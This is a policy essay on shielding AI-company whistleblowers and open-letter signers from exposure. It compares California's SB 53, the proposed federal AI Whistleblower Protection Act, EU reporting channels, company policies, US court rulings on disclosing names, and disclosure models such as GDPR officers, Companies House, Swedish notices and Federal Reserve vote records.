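The evaluator who found the missing test would be in a fairly strong position. Publishing a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks California law, and any employee may report lawbreaking to the authorities. A dangerous model that breaks no law is harder to report. Only covered employees are protected if they report one, and the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

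SB 53's covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people who work on safety, but courts may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. The group excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, and the staff of independent evaluators. A narrow group also weakens anonymity. If a company lets only 30 people use the channel, it knows that one of those 30 wrote each report, and SB 53 does not explicitly stop it from trying to find out which.

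SB 53 does not explicitly protect people who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It also sets no confidentiality rules for reports to the state, though an older section of the labour code protects callers to the attorney general's hotline during the first review. Employees may use the internal channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

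The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

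### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a reported danger counts under the bill only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and that the bill does not define an appropriate response. The imagined company could point to its release committee's meeting as a response, and the safety lead would then have to prove that the meeting was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out people who work for outside evaluators,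 who may be the first to see that a developer has published only the favourable results. These people would need protection from the developer as well as from their own employer, because the developer could end the contract.

Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Any of these proposals that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. The Information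 has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### The European channel

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can send documents anonymously in any EU language, then use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Members of the public must use a separate complaints tool and identify themselves. This difference is sensible because customers rarely risk retaliation from an employer for complaining.

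From 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025)). It requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. Only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. The directive also protects people who go public in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

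OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before revealing the identity of someone who reports wrongdoing appears only in the European appendix to its policy, so an evaluator in Dublin has that promise in writing and a colleague in San Francisco does not. The colleague could probably use the AI Office's tool, but it is doubtful that European law would help them if they were fired in California.

### Comparing the companies' policies

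The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten in late 2025. In its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The scores rely partly on the companies' own survey answers, and they date from before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

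The three companies with the highest averages differ widely on individual measures. Google scored 2 for protecting the identities of reporters and of other people named in reports, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10. Google and Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people they protect, and OpenAI scored 3. All three scored well on ways to submit a report and badly on what happens afterward. No company scored any points for an appeals process, for protecting the staff who investigate reports, or for checking for at least 12 months that nobody has retaliated. An evaluator at one of the top three could therefore easily send an anonymous report but have no way to challenge the response.

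OpenAI has since improved its policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts eight of the group's 13 recommendations as wholly or partly met, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still has no appeal process, and it does not promise the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide them in practice, but employees who do not know to expect a monthly update cannot notice that it is missing. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies when AIWI wrote.

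In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to a British MP, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical book about the company, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging it. Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

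### What unnamed insiders achieved

AIWI selected 30 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders stayed unnamed, and judged that 16 concerned AI safety. The group says this was more than all the named cases it had documented in almost a decade. Because AIWI selected the cases, they don't show what share of insiders prefer to stay unnamed. Some of the sources in the 16 cases were government officials, one case concerned the financing of data centres, and another included an OpenAI employee who criticised the company under his own name.

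Most of these people were confidential sources for journalists, who usually know who their sources are. Readers relied on the newspaper to confirm that the sources were genuine, which is a form of verified anonymity. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut testing from months to days. Readers could not question them, but eight matching reports are much harder to dismiss than one, and the evaluation group METR supported their accounts.

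Documents had even more effect. Reuters obtained 200 pages of internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the rules were real and revised them, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In other cases the effect is less certain. French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts of ignored warnings, but police rarely organise a raid that quickly, so they had probably planned it already.

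An insider who is unsure whether a problem is serious can ask independent experts before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders do this anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An evaluator, for example, could ask whether leaving out a particular kind of test matters, without naming the company or the model.

### Speaking under one's own name

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low (State of AI, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That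 AI Could Kill Us*, 2026). On 10 September, people familiar with Senate negotiations told the news outlet Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

Coxon's warning was a judgement about where the industry was heading, not evidence from a leaked document or a hidden incident, so people weighed it by who he was. He had spent three years training models at the two companies he criticised, and he was giving up his career in the industry. Readers could easily have ignored the same words from an unnamed employee. Meta's chatbot rules, by contrast, were damning whoever had handed them over. An insider with records can therefore stay unnamed and lose little credibility, while one who offers an expert opinion loses most of it.

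Speaking openly can be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Coxon and David Robinson spoke as they left, when their employers had less power over them. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) covered Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture in October. Hubinger spoke while employed, but he runs a research team and would be hard to replace. A junior evaluator would have less job security and would be more exposed by speaking out.

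### Protecting the person accused

The manager who removed the test could have had a good reason, such as a fault in the test. The report could also come from a rival who wants the manager's job. Either way, the manager may face an accusation from someone they cannot identify or question. The manager is still better off than the defendants before Peru's faceless judges, provided that the anonymous person only starts the inquiry and a named person decides it.

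An accused manager needs confidentiality as much as the evaluator who reported them, because an accusation can ruin a career before anyone has checked it. OpenAI promises to share the names of those involved only with people who need them. SB 53 offers less protection, since it requires companies to send disclosures to officers and directors every quarter and has no provision for removing the names of junior staff. A company could tell the board the allegation, the accused person's role and the progress of the inquiry, and add the name only if investigators find evidence of wrongdoing.

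Corroborating evidence protects both the evaluator and the accused manager. If the company's logs record that the manager deleted the test an hour before the release committee met, the manager can respond to that evidence without knowing who pointed to it, and the evaluator never has to testify. But if the only evidence is that the manager told the evaluator to keep quiet, the case depends on whether the evaluator is telling the truth. An investigator who knows the evaluator's identity can compare both accounts and look for a grudge. If the evaluator insists on complete anonymity, the company should not discipline anyone on that allegation alone. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false reports, but it cannot punish them if it doesn't know who they are.

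Investigators should tell the manager the allegation and give them time to reply before reaching a finding. Too much detail can expose the evaluator. If investigators ask about a remark the manager made while alone with the evaluator, the manager will know who reported it. Investigators should ask the evaluator's permission before using that detail, and drop it if the evaluator refuses. OpenAI says its process is fair to both sides, but its policy does not give the accused a right to see the allegation or to appeal.

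When people do not trust the internal process, these disputes become public. In 2021 an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, saying the company had ignored her internal complaints. The Future of Life Institute records that Alibaba fired the manager, then fired her for "spreading false information". A vice-president who had resigned over the case sued her for defamation, denying that he had ignored her complaint.

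Sometimes the person who raised a concern is also accused of misconduct. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell whether she discriminated against him or the allegation was a pretext. An investigator independent of OpenAI's management could examine the allegation and her objections together, then publish a finding without naming the male employee.

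## Signing open letters and safety pledges

An employee who thinks their company is heading in the wrong direction may have no specific misconduct to report, but they can sign an open letter with colleagues who share the worry. The letter's influence depends on how many people sign and who they are, so organisers usually publish the signers' names, employers and job titles. Readers can use this list to judge how much support the letter has and to hold signers to what they signed, but people looking for AI staff to blame can use it too.

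More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, the day it appeared. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. The same day, the pseudonymous user akrolsmir (2026) posted a plain-text copy of the list of signers, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on a code-sharing site, with 867 named signers and 267 unnamed ones. Signers can ask the organisers to remove their names, but the copy will remain. The list added almost nothing to the exposure of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it may have added more for the recruiters and sales staff who signed, because it put their names beside an opinion on a disputed subject.

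The list also included information that companies had not yet made public. It gave Saachi Jain's title as OpenAI's head of safety three weeks before OpenAI's statement about its Preparedness team did. It also named Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, so when they resigned that autumn, readers could check that both had shown concern while they still had jobs to lose.

### Executives, employees and outside experts

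A chief executive's signature can commit a company if the pledge is specific enough to break. The executives who signed the White House accord agreed to set up particular layers of control, and outsiders can check whether they do. Amodei's signature on the July letter commits Anthropic to very little, because the letter only asks the government to act, but critics can still compare the letter with the company's conduct. In November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a similar comparison, accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

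Employees usually cannot commit their company, so they sign to influence it or to inform the public. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their managers to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They were opposing a deal their employers were negotiating. The July letter was hardly dissent, because thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down. When the boss has signed, an employee risks little at work by signing too, and a senior colleague who doesn't sign may have to explain why.

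Employees often add that they are signing in a personal capacity. Google and OpenAI staff did so in March when they backed Anthropic in court, according to Fortune (2026). The phrase makes clear that the employer has not approved the opinion. It does little to protect the signer, because an angry stranger still sees the company's name beside theirs.

Outside experts can lend their reputation to a statement only by signing their names. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, picked out Nobel and Turing prize winners among the signers of the November statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Because the signers gave their names, readers can see that one of them, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and can discount his signature if they wish.

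### How organisers handled names

In June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Six signed anonymously, including all the current OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). Readers had to take the word of the seven named signers that the other six existed, which is reasonable for a group of 13 but would not work for hundreds.

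The letter about the Pentagon had more than 450 signers when Engadget counted, about half of them unnamed. The organisers did not work for any AI company and checked that every signer was a current employee. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) also reported that signers could choose to stay unnamed.

| Letter | Signers | Unnamed | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | None described in the letter |
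| Letter about the Pentagon, February 2026 | Over 450 | About half | Organisers confirmed current employment |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 267 (24%) | Reported as verified |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, November 2026 | Over 1,000 within a week | None on the launch-day list | Email confirmation |

The share of unnamed signers was highest in the two letters that criticised the signers' own employers, which suggests that employees feared their managers more than strangers. But different people signed each letter, and the form for the November statement required a full name. The Center for AI Safety's count of over 1,000 signers appears in Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #86*.

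Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the July signers as verified, but readers cannot repeat the check for the unnamed ones. Confirming an email address proves only that somebody controls it. The Future of Life Institute also has staff review every signature published on its own letters, and calls one "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. Its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development at first carried false signatures, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed a pause.

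A message to a work address is better proof that someone is an employee, and the Center for AI Safety used such messages for a 2023 statement on AI risk. But the company could search its mail system for the confirmation. An unnamed critic would be safer proving where they work on a video call from a personal phone.

No widely reported case links a dismissal or harassment campaign to signing any of these letters. This is weak evidence that signing is safe, because people often keep threats to themselves, and those with the most to fear either signed anonymously or did not sign. CU Boulder Today's *Fear of political doxing may push some Americans out of public life* (2026) describes research suggesting that doxxing most discourages people with less firmly held political views. If that is also true of AI staff, a letter that doesn't allow anonymous signatures will overrepresent people who are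 very sure of their position.

### When a government demands the list

An organiser who promises to keep signers' names secret can do so until a government or court demands them. American law on such demands dates from the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP gave Alabama the names of its officers and directors and the number of its members there, but refused to identify ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

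In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the NAACP did not have to give the state the names of its ordinary members. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced physical threats. Alabama did not need the names to establish whether the NAACP had broken the state's rules on out-of-state organisations.

The Court turned this reasoning into a test in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It upheld a law requiring political parties to name their donors, but said that a minor party could win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would bring threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private individuals. The party can use evidence of what has happened to its members or, if it is new, to people with similar views.

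*Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982) shows how much evidence of harassment is enough to exempt a group from disclosure. The Court ruled that Ohio could not make the Socialist Workers Party, which had about 60 members in the state, name its donors or the people its campaign paid. The party's supporters had received hate mail and threatening phone calls, someone had fired shots at one of its offices, and the FBI had spied on it for years. In one year, 22 members, including four in Ohio, were fired for belonging to the party.

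In *Doe v. Reed*, the signers of a petition did not meet the test. Opponents of a 2009 Washington State law that expanded the rights of domestic partners, including same-sex couples, petitioned for a referendum on it. According to Courthouse News, 137,000 people signed. The sheets listed their names and addresses, and two groups planned to post the names online in searchable form.

The sponsor and some of the signers sued. They argued that the state could not release any referendum petition and, separately, that it could not release this one because its signers would face harassment (U.S. Supreme Court, 2010). The justices rejected the broader claim by eight votes to one, partly because the public can help to catch forged or invalid signatures. Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, wrote that making people stand up in public for their political acts "fosters civic courage, without which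 democracy is doomed". The Court sent the harassment claim back to the trial judge, Benjamin Settle.

Settle ruled against the signers on 17 October 2011. They had offered only a few witnesses, who testified that the police had responded well enough or that they had not needed the police, according to Election Law Blog's *Breaking News*. In a statement, the Washington State Attorney General quoted the judge's view that the plaintiffs had "only supplied evidence that hurts rather than helps its case". The judge treated the experience of the campaign's donors, whose names were already public, as the closest comparison, according to a passage of the ruling on the partisan site Daily Kos (2011). He found that the plaintiffs had not shown that those donors had suffered enough threats or harassment. He also set aside incidents from an earlier campaign in California as stale.

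The ruling also rested on the view that only minor parties and "fringe" groups could use the exemption. Samuel Alito attacked this reasoning when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to block the release of the names in *Doe v. Reed*, writing in dissent that the Court's earlier assurance of protection had proved "empty". The Ninth Circuit recorded in 2012 that the state had begun releasing the petitions immediately after Settle's decision. It dismissed the signers' appeal as moot because the names were already public, so no later court could have undone the harm if Settle had misjudged the danger.

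*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made some demands for names easier to resist. California required charities to give its attorney general a list of their largest donors. The state was supposed to keep these lists confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The foundation, a conservative charity, presented evidence of threats against its supporters. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for every charity, by six votes to three, because California collected tens of thousands of lists and rarely used them to start investigations. In dissent, Sonia Sotomayor objected that most charities had not shown that disclosure would harm their donors.

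### What an AI employee would have to prove

A company's lawyers may be more likely than a government to ask who signed a letter. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders for documents or testimony) to seven non-profits, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Several had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and its chief strategy officer said the company wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating. A company could also subpoena an organiser's list of employees who signed anonymously, and the organiser would have to persuade a judge to protect it.

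An employee relying on the reasonable probability test would need evidence about people like themselves. The firebombing of Altman's home would not help much, because nothing connects the alleged attacker's list to an open letter. The threats against Anthropic's staff would help if the employee could show that the senders were angry about similar opinions. If the police had dealt with the threats, a judge who followed Settle would count that against the employee.

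The 867 named signers of the July letter would be the obvious comparison, as the known donors were in Washington. If an organiser asked all of them a year later and none had received a threat, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk would be about 3 ÷ 867, or 0.35%, which a judge would be unlikely to call a reasonable probability. If 90 of them had received threats, the risk would be about 10%, and the employee would have a much stronger case. Nobody has published such a survey, so the organisers of future letters could help signers by running one.

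A judge who limited the exemption to fringe groups would probably refuse it to people who signed the same letter as Anthropic's chief executive. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter would have a better claim because they were a small group criticising powerful companies. The test covers reprisals by private parties, including employers, so they could also cite OpenAI's threat to the shares of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories.

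The test is hard for the first people facing a new kind of threat to meet, because they have to prove a danger that few others have experienced or reported. An employee might do better to argue, as the foundation did in California, that whoever wants the names has no real use for them. That argument would not help a safety lead if a regulator wanted their name in order to ask about a release, because the regulator would have a clear use for it. Courts would also probably treat such a request as ordinary business regulation.

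### Counting signers by seniority

The NAACP named its leaders and gave only a number for everyone else. The organisers of an open letter could do the same. They would check each signer's job, name the executives and any others who agreed, and publish a count of the rest by employer and seniority.

A count of signatures by employer is weak evidence of what a company's experts think. The researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of staff at Google's AI business had signed the July letter by the first evening. The percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. OpenAI's 3.3% could be a small fringe, or it could include most of the people there who understand the risks best. The organisers could have shown which, without publishing names, by reporting how many of each company's senior safety researchers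 had signed (a hypothetical 30 out of 50, for example).

Most readers of the July letter would have lost little if all its junior signers had been unnamed. Its website showed 20 signers, nearly all of them senior, and visitors had to click to see the others. The letter listed its 267 unnamed signers by employer but not by rank, so readers could not tell whether they were directors or new graduates. Adding ranks would have made those signatures more informative.

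However, job titles don't reliably show rank. Many signers from OpenAI and Anthropic are listed only as "Member of Technical Staff", including Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram. The organisers would have to choose their own measure of seniority, such as years of experience or the number of people someone manages, and readers would have to trust them to apply it consistently.

Published counts can expose signers in small groups. If organisers report that three of a company's four vice-presidents signed, a manager can guess that any one of them did and be right three times out of four. Organisers could merge any group with fewer than, say, ten signers into a larger one. They should also update the counts in batches, because if a total drops from 41 to 40 the day after a manager confronts an employee, the manager can infer that the employee had signed.

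Readers cannot check whether an unnamed signer stands to gain, question the signer, or find out five years later whether the signer kept to their position. They would have learned less about the July letter from Coxon's resignation if he had signed anonymously. This matters most when a signer makes a promise or offers expert judgement, so executives and outside experts should sign by name or not at all. Employees who ask for a policy promise nothing, and a reliable count of them gives readers most of the information their names would.

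The organisers would still hold a list of everyone they had checked. Ethereum IPTF, a group that studies privacy technology, makes this objection to official petitions, noting that in 18 of the EU's 27 countries, people who sign a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the EU, must give the authorities a national identity or passport number. Organisers of an open letter could delete each name after checking it, but then they could not spot anyone who signed twice. They could instead keep a scrambled code made from each signer's email address. Anyone with the company's staff directory could scramble every address in the same way and look for matches, so the scrambling would also need a secret key, which the organisers would destroy when signing closed.

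## Who sees a name, and when

Organisers of an open letter can destroy their secret key when signing closes, because nobody will need to question an unnamed signer years later. But somebody has to keep the names of the people behind a model's release, because a court will want to know who approved the model if it does serious harm after two years. A rule can still control who sees the names, how soon, and what appears beside them. Legislators and central banks have tried several such rules, mostly for officials.

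### Naming people by what they can decide

The simplest rule is to name people above a certain rank and give only job titles or numbers for everyone below it. The MPs who examined SAGE, the committee of scientists that advised the British government on covid, wanted this rule for civil servants. To apply it, a company or a legislator lists the posts with the power to approve, delay or stop a release, publishes the names of the people who hold them, and describes the rest of the staff by function.

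Job titles are as poor a threshold here as in open letters, because a company could give the decision to someone it calls a member of technical staff. Its chief executive could also delegate the decision to an unnamed deputy, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows. Legislators can close this gap by placing the duty on whoever has the power to decide, whatever their title, and by keeping the chief executive responsible for a deputy's decisions.

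Some people hold a senior post but have little power. A list that puts the name of a safety lead who can only advise beside the chief executive's would suggest that the two made the decision together.

### A published post, with the name on a regulator's file

The EU's data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or GDPR, offers a model for people who advise and check but do not decide. Public authorities, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of the law. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the national regulator.

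A data protection officer's contact details can be a phone number or an email address. Thomas Helbing's *Designation of the Data Protection Officer*, a German lawyer's guide, and ODO 24's *GDPR questions and answers*, from a Polish consultancy, both say the law does not require the organisation to publish the officer's name. European regulators' joint guidelines let the organisation and the officer decide whether to publish the name, but treat giving it to the regulator as essential. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, keeps the details in a register, according to its *Data Protection Register FAQs* (2026).

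Someone who wants to know what a company holds about them can write to its published address, and it makes little difference to them who replies. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can complain to the regulator, which knows whom to question. After a data breach, the organisation must give the regulator either the officer's name or another contact point. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also give them one or the other. People are angriest after a breach, so an organisation worried about its officer's safety would do better to give the other contact point.

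The arrangement depends on the rule that organisations may not dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job. Most AI safety staff lack this protection. Without that rule, a company could quietly replace an officer whose name the public never knew. The regulator also has to check that the register is current and that somebody reads the inbox.

The public does not need to know a data protection officer's name, because the GDPR holds the organisation, not the officer, responsible for breaking the law. The same reasoning applies to a safety lead who can only object and to evaluators who only run tests, but not to a chief executive who approves a release.

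### A public register with a safety exemption

British company law lets the public see the names of people who run or control companies, unless they are in danger. Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies, publishes the names of directors and of "people with significant control", broadly anyone who owns or controls more than a quarter of a company. It hides home addresses and full dates of birth from the public by default, but gives them to credit reference agencies and authorities such as the police.

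People can apply for more protection if they, or someone they live with, are at serious risk of violence or intimidation because of what the company does. The guidance's examples are people targeted by activists, people licensed for animal research and people in the defence industry. A director can stop the registrar from passing their home address to credit reference agencies, but their name stays public however serious the threat. A person with significant control can have all their details removed, so that the register shows only that a protected person exists. The difference makes some sense because directors run the company, but a controlling owner can dismiss them, and outsiders may want the owner's name most.

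An application costs £100 and must be sent by post with evidence, such as a police incident number or a recording of a threat. Applicants can instead show that they work for an organisation whose activities put them at risk, so an AI company's owner could apply before receiving a personal threat. American courts ask for a "reasonable probability" of harassment, which the first people to face a new danger struggle to prove. The registrar withholds the information while it considers the case, which takes at least 30 days and can take a year. If it refuses, the applicant has 28 days to appeal to the High Court, and the owner's details become public from 42 days after the refusal. The police can ask for the details throughout.

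This procedure is generous to weak applications. An applicant with no real case gets at least 30 days of secrecy during processing and 42 more after the refusal, about ten weeks in all, and then gets the £100 back. That would outlast most of the press coverage of a disputed model release. The criminal offence of making a false statement does not cover exaggerated worries.

The registrar also decides with less information than it once did. The UK government's *Protection regime company guidance* (2016) described an assessment of each application before the registrar decided. Companies House no longer asks a relevant authority how serious the risk is, so its staff rely on what the applicant sends. No one revisits the decision, and protection lasts until the person says they no longer need it, so an owner who received threats in 2026 could still be absent from the register in 2046.

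Despite these weaknesses, the UK has reused the model. Companies House's *Apply to protect your details on the Register of Overseas Entities* describes similar protection for the owners of foreign companies that hold British land.

### Leaving the name out of the letter

Swedish officials usually work in the open, since the public has a right to see most government documents. On 2 July 2025 Sweden raised the penalties for threatening officials. At the same time, according to the Riksdag's *Scale of penalties raised for threats and violence against public sector employees*, it explicitly allowed agencies to leave a decision-maker's name out of written notices if they have reason to fear that the official will face threats, harassment or other serious trouble.

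Suppose a Swedish agency orders a man to repay a benefit, and he has shouted at its staff on the phone. The agency records the name of the official who decided the case in its file but leaves it out of the decision letter. He can still get the name by phoning to ask. The Swedish Government's *Ett starkare skydd för offentliganställda mot våld, hot och trakasserier m.m* (2025), the bill that introduced this rule, says its main purpose is to limit what people do in the heat of the moment. The rule therefore delays an angry person in getting the name, though anyone patient can still get it with little effort.

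Several official bodies doubted that the proposal would achieve much. The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, expected a marginal effect and did not endorse it. The Parliamentary Ombudsman opposed it, saying there can be good reasons to put the decision-maker's name in a notice. Stockholm's administrative court of appeal thought that officials were most exposed when they met people face to face, and that they feared a published name because of how much else a search engine would reveal. The Tax Agency warned that leaving out the name could make matters worse, because the recipient would often guess why.

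The government told the Tax Agency that agencies also leave names out for other reasons, and suggested sending a new letter instead of a copy with the names blacked out. On effectiveness, it cited the Enforcement Authority, which collects debts and had found that showing fewer staff names in its notices made employees feel safer. That finding only shows how staff feel, and the government admitted that nobody could predict how well the rule would work. Since a recipient can still get the name by asking, even a small benefit would justify the rule.

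Agencies may apply the rule differently. The Security Service said that assessing every case was impractical, and the government agreed that an agency could also rely on the type of case if serious trouble was common enough in such cases. But in *Nya bestämmelser om starkare skydd för offentliganställda*, a memo for social services staff in Helsingborg, Andersson (2025) says that they generally cannot make the assessment for a whole type of case. A social worker there might include a name in a letter where a colleague elsewhere would omit it.

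The closest equivalent at an AI company is a message telling a user that staff have closed their account. The user needs the reasons and a way to appeal, and the company can keep the moderator's name only in its own records.

Sweden went further for police who work against organised crime. The Swedish Government's *Starkt skydd för vissa polisanställda* lets the police authority allow them to use an identifier other than their name, such as a number, in decisions and other documents. Legislators limited the rule to five years from April 2024, so they will have to review how it has worked before they can keep it.

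### Recorded votes and delayed release

Recording each member's vote prevents a committee from spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody bears it, as can otherwise happen. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting Federal Open Market Committee has published its members' votes in the statement after each meeting since 2002, according to International Business Times' *Federal Reserve*. The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its discussions without saying who argued what. A middle course is to publish the tally and keep the individual votes sealed for a time.

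A split vote only partly hides how each member of a small committee voted. If seven known members approve a decision five to two, an outsider with no other information would put the chance that any given member voted yes at 5/7, or 71%. If the chair has announced voting yes, the chance for each of the other six is 4/6, or 67%. Members may also settle the matter beforehand and vote unanimously for show, leaving no record of their disagreement.

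The Federal Reserve deals with that by releasing more detail as time passes, on a schedule set out in its *Transcripts and other historical materials*. Minutes, which summarise the reasoning, come out three weeks after the decision. The *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), for example, appeared on 18 November. Transcripts follow after about five years. The officials' individual economic forecasts also come out after five years, with random numbers in place of names. For forecasts made up to 2015, the key that links numbers to names came out after ten years, but since 2016 it has come out after five.

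The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in releasing transcripts of its meetings came out of pressure from Congress in 1993. Henry Gonzalez, a congressman and persistent critic of the bank, was pressing it to open its meetings when it emerged that it had kept transcripts going back 17 years. Todd (2016), in *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history by the bank's Kansas City branch, says that some governors had probably known about the transcripts for years, while several regional presidents seem to have learned of them only when the chairman, Alan Greenspan, was about to tell Congress. Gonzalez wanted video of the meetings within as little as 60 days. Several committee members thought a three-year delay would be enough. Greenspan and others chose five years, mainly because they thought it was the longest they could hold the transcripts and still have the Justice Department's support against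 a freedom of information request. The delay is often longer in practice because the bank releases a whole calendar year at a time.

The episode works as a natural experiment because members had believed that the bank erased its tapes. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to compare what members said before and after they knew that the public would eventually read it. Meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members used more numbers. They then compared newer members with more experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation still to build.

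In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newcomers covered more topics and spoke in more quantitative terms. In the later debate about what to do, which is more spontaneous, they interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They seem to have worked harder and conformed more. Their choice of topics influenced colleagues more than before, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit was at least as large as the harm. The study covers one committee under one chairman, so the balance could differ elsewhere.

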